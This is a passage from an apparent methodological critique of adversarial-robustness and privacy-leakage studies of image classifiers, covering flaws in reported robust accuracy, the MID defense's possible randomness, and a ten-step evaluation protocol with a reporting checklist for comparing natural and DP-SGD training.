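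They measured natural accuracy on the test images but robust accuracy on 1,024 validation images. As a result, the undefended ResNet-18 has a higher robust accuracy at the smallest budget (95.9%) than natural accuracy (95.0%). Robust accuracy cannot exceed natural accuracy on the same images, because the attacker can always leave an image unchanged. They also used the validation images to choose which version of each network to keep, which may have raised the robust scores slightly.

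The results for a defense called MID show why attacks should be combined image by image. On CelebA with a ResNet-152, each of AutoAttack's four attacks alone left between 72.0% and 73.3% accuracy at the smallest budget, but only 57.4% of the images were classified correctly under all four. Reporting accuracy under the strongest single attack would have overstated robust accuracy by nearly 15 points.

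A gap that large at such a small perturbation budget is suspicious. If a network's answers are partly random, it may misclassify an image on any attempt, so the combined score falls with each added attack even if the attacks have no effect. MID passes its features through an information bottleneck, a layer that often adds random noise. Classifying the same unmodified images several times would test for this. If the answers change, the network breaks RobustBench's rule against randomness, and the usual AutoAttack score isn't reliable.

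To separate robustness from natural accuracy, Torp and colleagues used a regression that predicts leakage from both. They conclude that natural accuracy adds little once robust accuracy is known. But the regression has only 18 networks, and for most of them, robust accuracy at the smallest budget is almost the same as natural accuracy, so the regression can hardly separate their effects. The 95% interval for natural accuracy is so wide that an extra ten points of accuracy could go with anything from ten points less leakage to ten points more. Training networks to similar accuracies, as Torp and colleagues did with early stopping, is more convincing than adjusting for accuracy afterwards.

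Their best evidence comes from an experiment in which they trained ten ResNet-152s and randomly assigned half of them to an extra loss term that rewards features an attacker can change with tiny perturbations. The rate of recognized reconstructions was 84% without the term and 6.5% with it. Five runs per group are enough to detect an effect that large. A study of DP-SGD could use the same design, with clipping and noise as the treatments and robust accuracy as the outcome.

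### A protocol

The following steps put these points in order for a comparison of natural and private training.

1. Fix everything that isn't part of the question. Use the same architecture (without batch normalization), pretrained weights, trainable layers, augmentation and image resolution for all four kinds of training.
2. Divide the data into training, validation and test images. Keep the test images for the final attacks.
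3. Tune all four kinds of training on the validation images, with the same number of trials. Do this once for natural accuracy and once for robust accuracy, and extend the search until the best settings no longer lie at its edge. Include natural networks that match the private ones in accuracy.
4. Retrain the chosen settings at least five times with new random seeds. Starting the four kinds of training from the same initial weights makes the comparison more precise.
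5. Test the attack code on a linear classifier, for which the exact answer is known, and check that saved adversarial images stay within the budget.
6. Run the full AutoAttack on the same test images for every network, in both the l-infinity and l2 norms. Use enough budgets to draw a curve, including small ones at which naturally trained networks still classify some images correctly. For tasks with two classes, replace the DLR loss with a margin loss.
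7. Run a longer gradient-free attack, such as Square Attack with more queries and several random starts. AutoAttack already includes a short version and, as Croce and colleagues explain, warns the user if it lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks.
8. Run the checks for gradient masking that Boenisch and colleagues collected. If one fails without a harmless explanation, design an attack for that network.
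9. Take the worst result for each image over all attacks. Croce and colleagues mention that an earlier benchmark drew criticism for averaging over attacks, which lets weak ones hide the damage from strong ones. An image that fails at one budget also fails at every larger budget in the same norm, so it doesn't need another attack there.
10. Compare the robustness curves and the accuracy-robustness frontiers. Use paired tests for differences between individual networks and the variation between training runs for differences between kinds of training.

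If a full evaluation of this kind takes too much computation, a fixed random sample of 1,000 test images is better than a weaker attack, because the sampling error is known and affects all the networks in the same way.

Other researchers can check the comparison if the paper reports:

- ε and δ, the accounting method, and whether the budget includes tuning;
- the noise multiplier, clipping norm, learning rate, momentum, batch size and number of steps;
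- the architecture and its normalization layers, the pretraining data, and which layers were trainable (RobustBench marks networks that used extra data, since this gives them an advantage);
- every setting in the search with its natural and robust accuracy, including those that did badly;
- the attacks, with their losses, steps, step sizes and restarts, and the pixel scale of the budgets;
- robust accuracy under each attack and under all of them together, for every training run;
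- the trained weights and the result for each test image.
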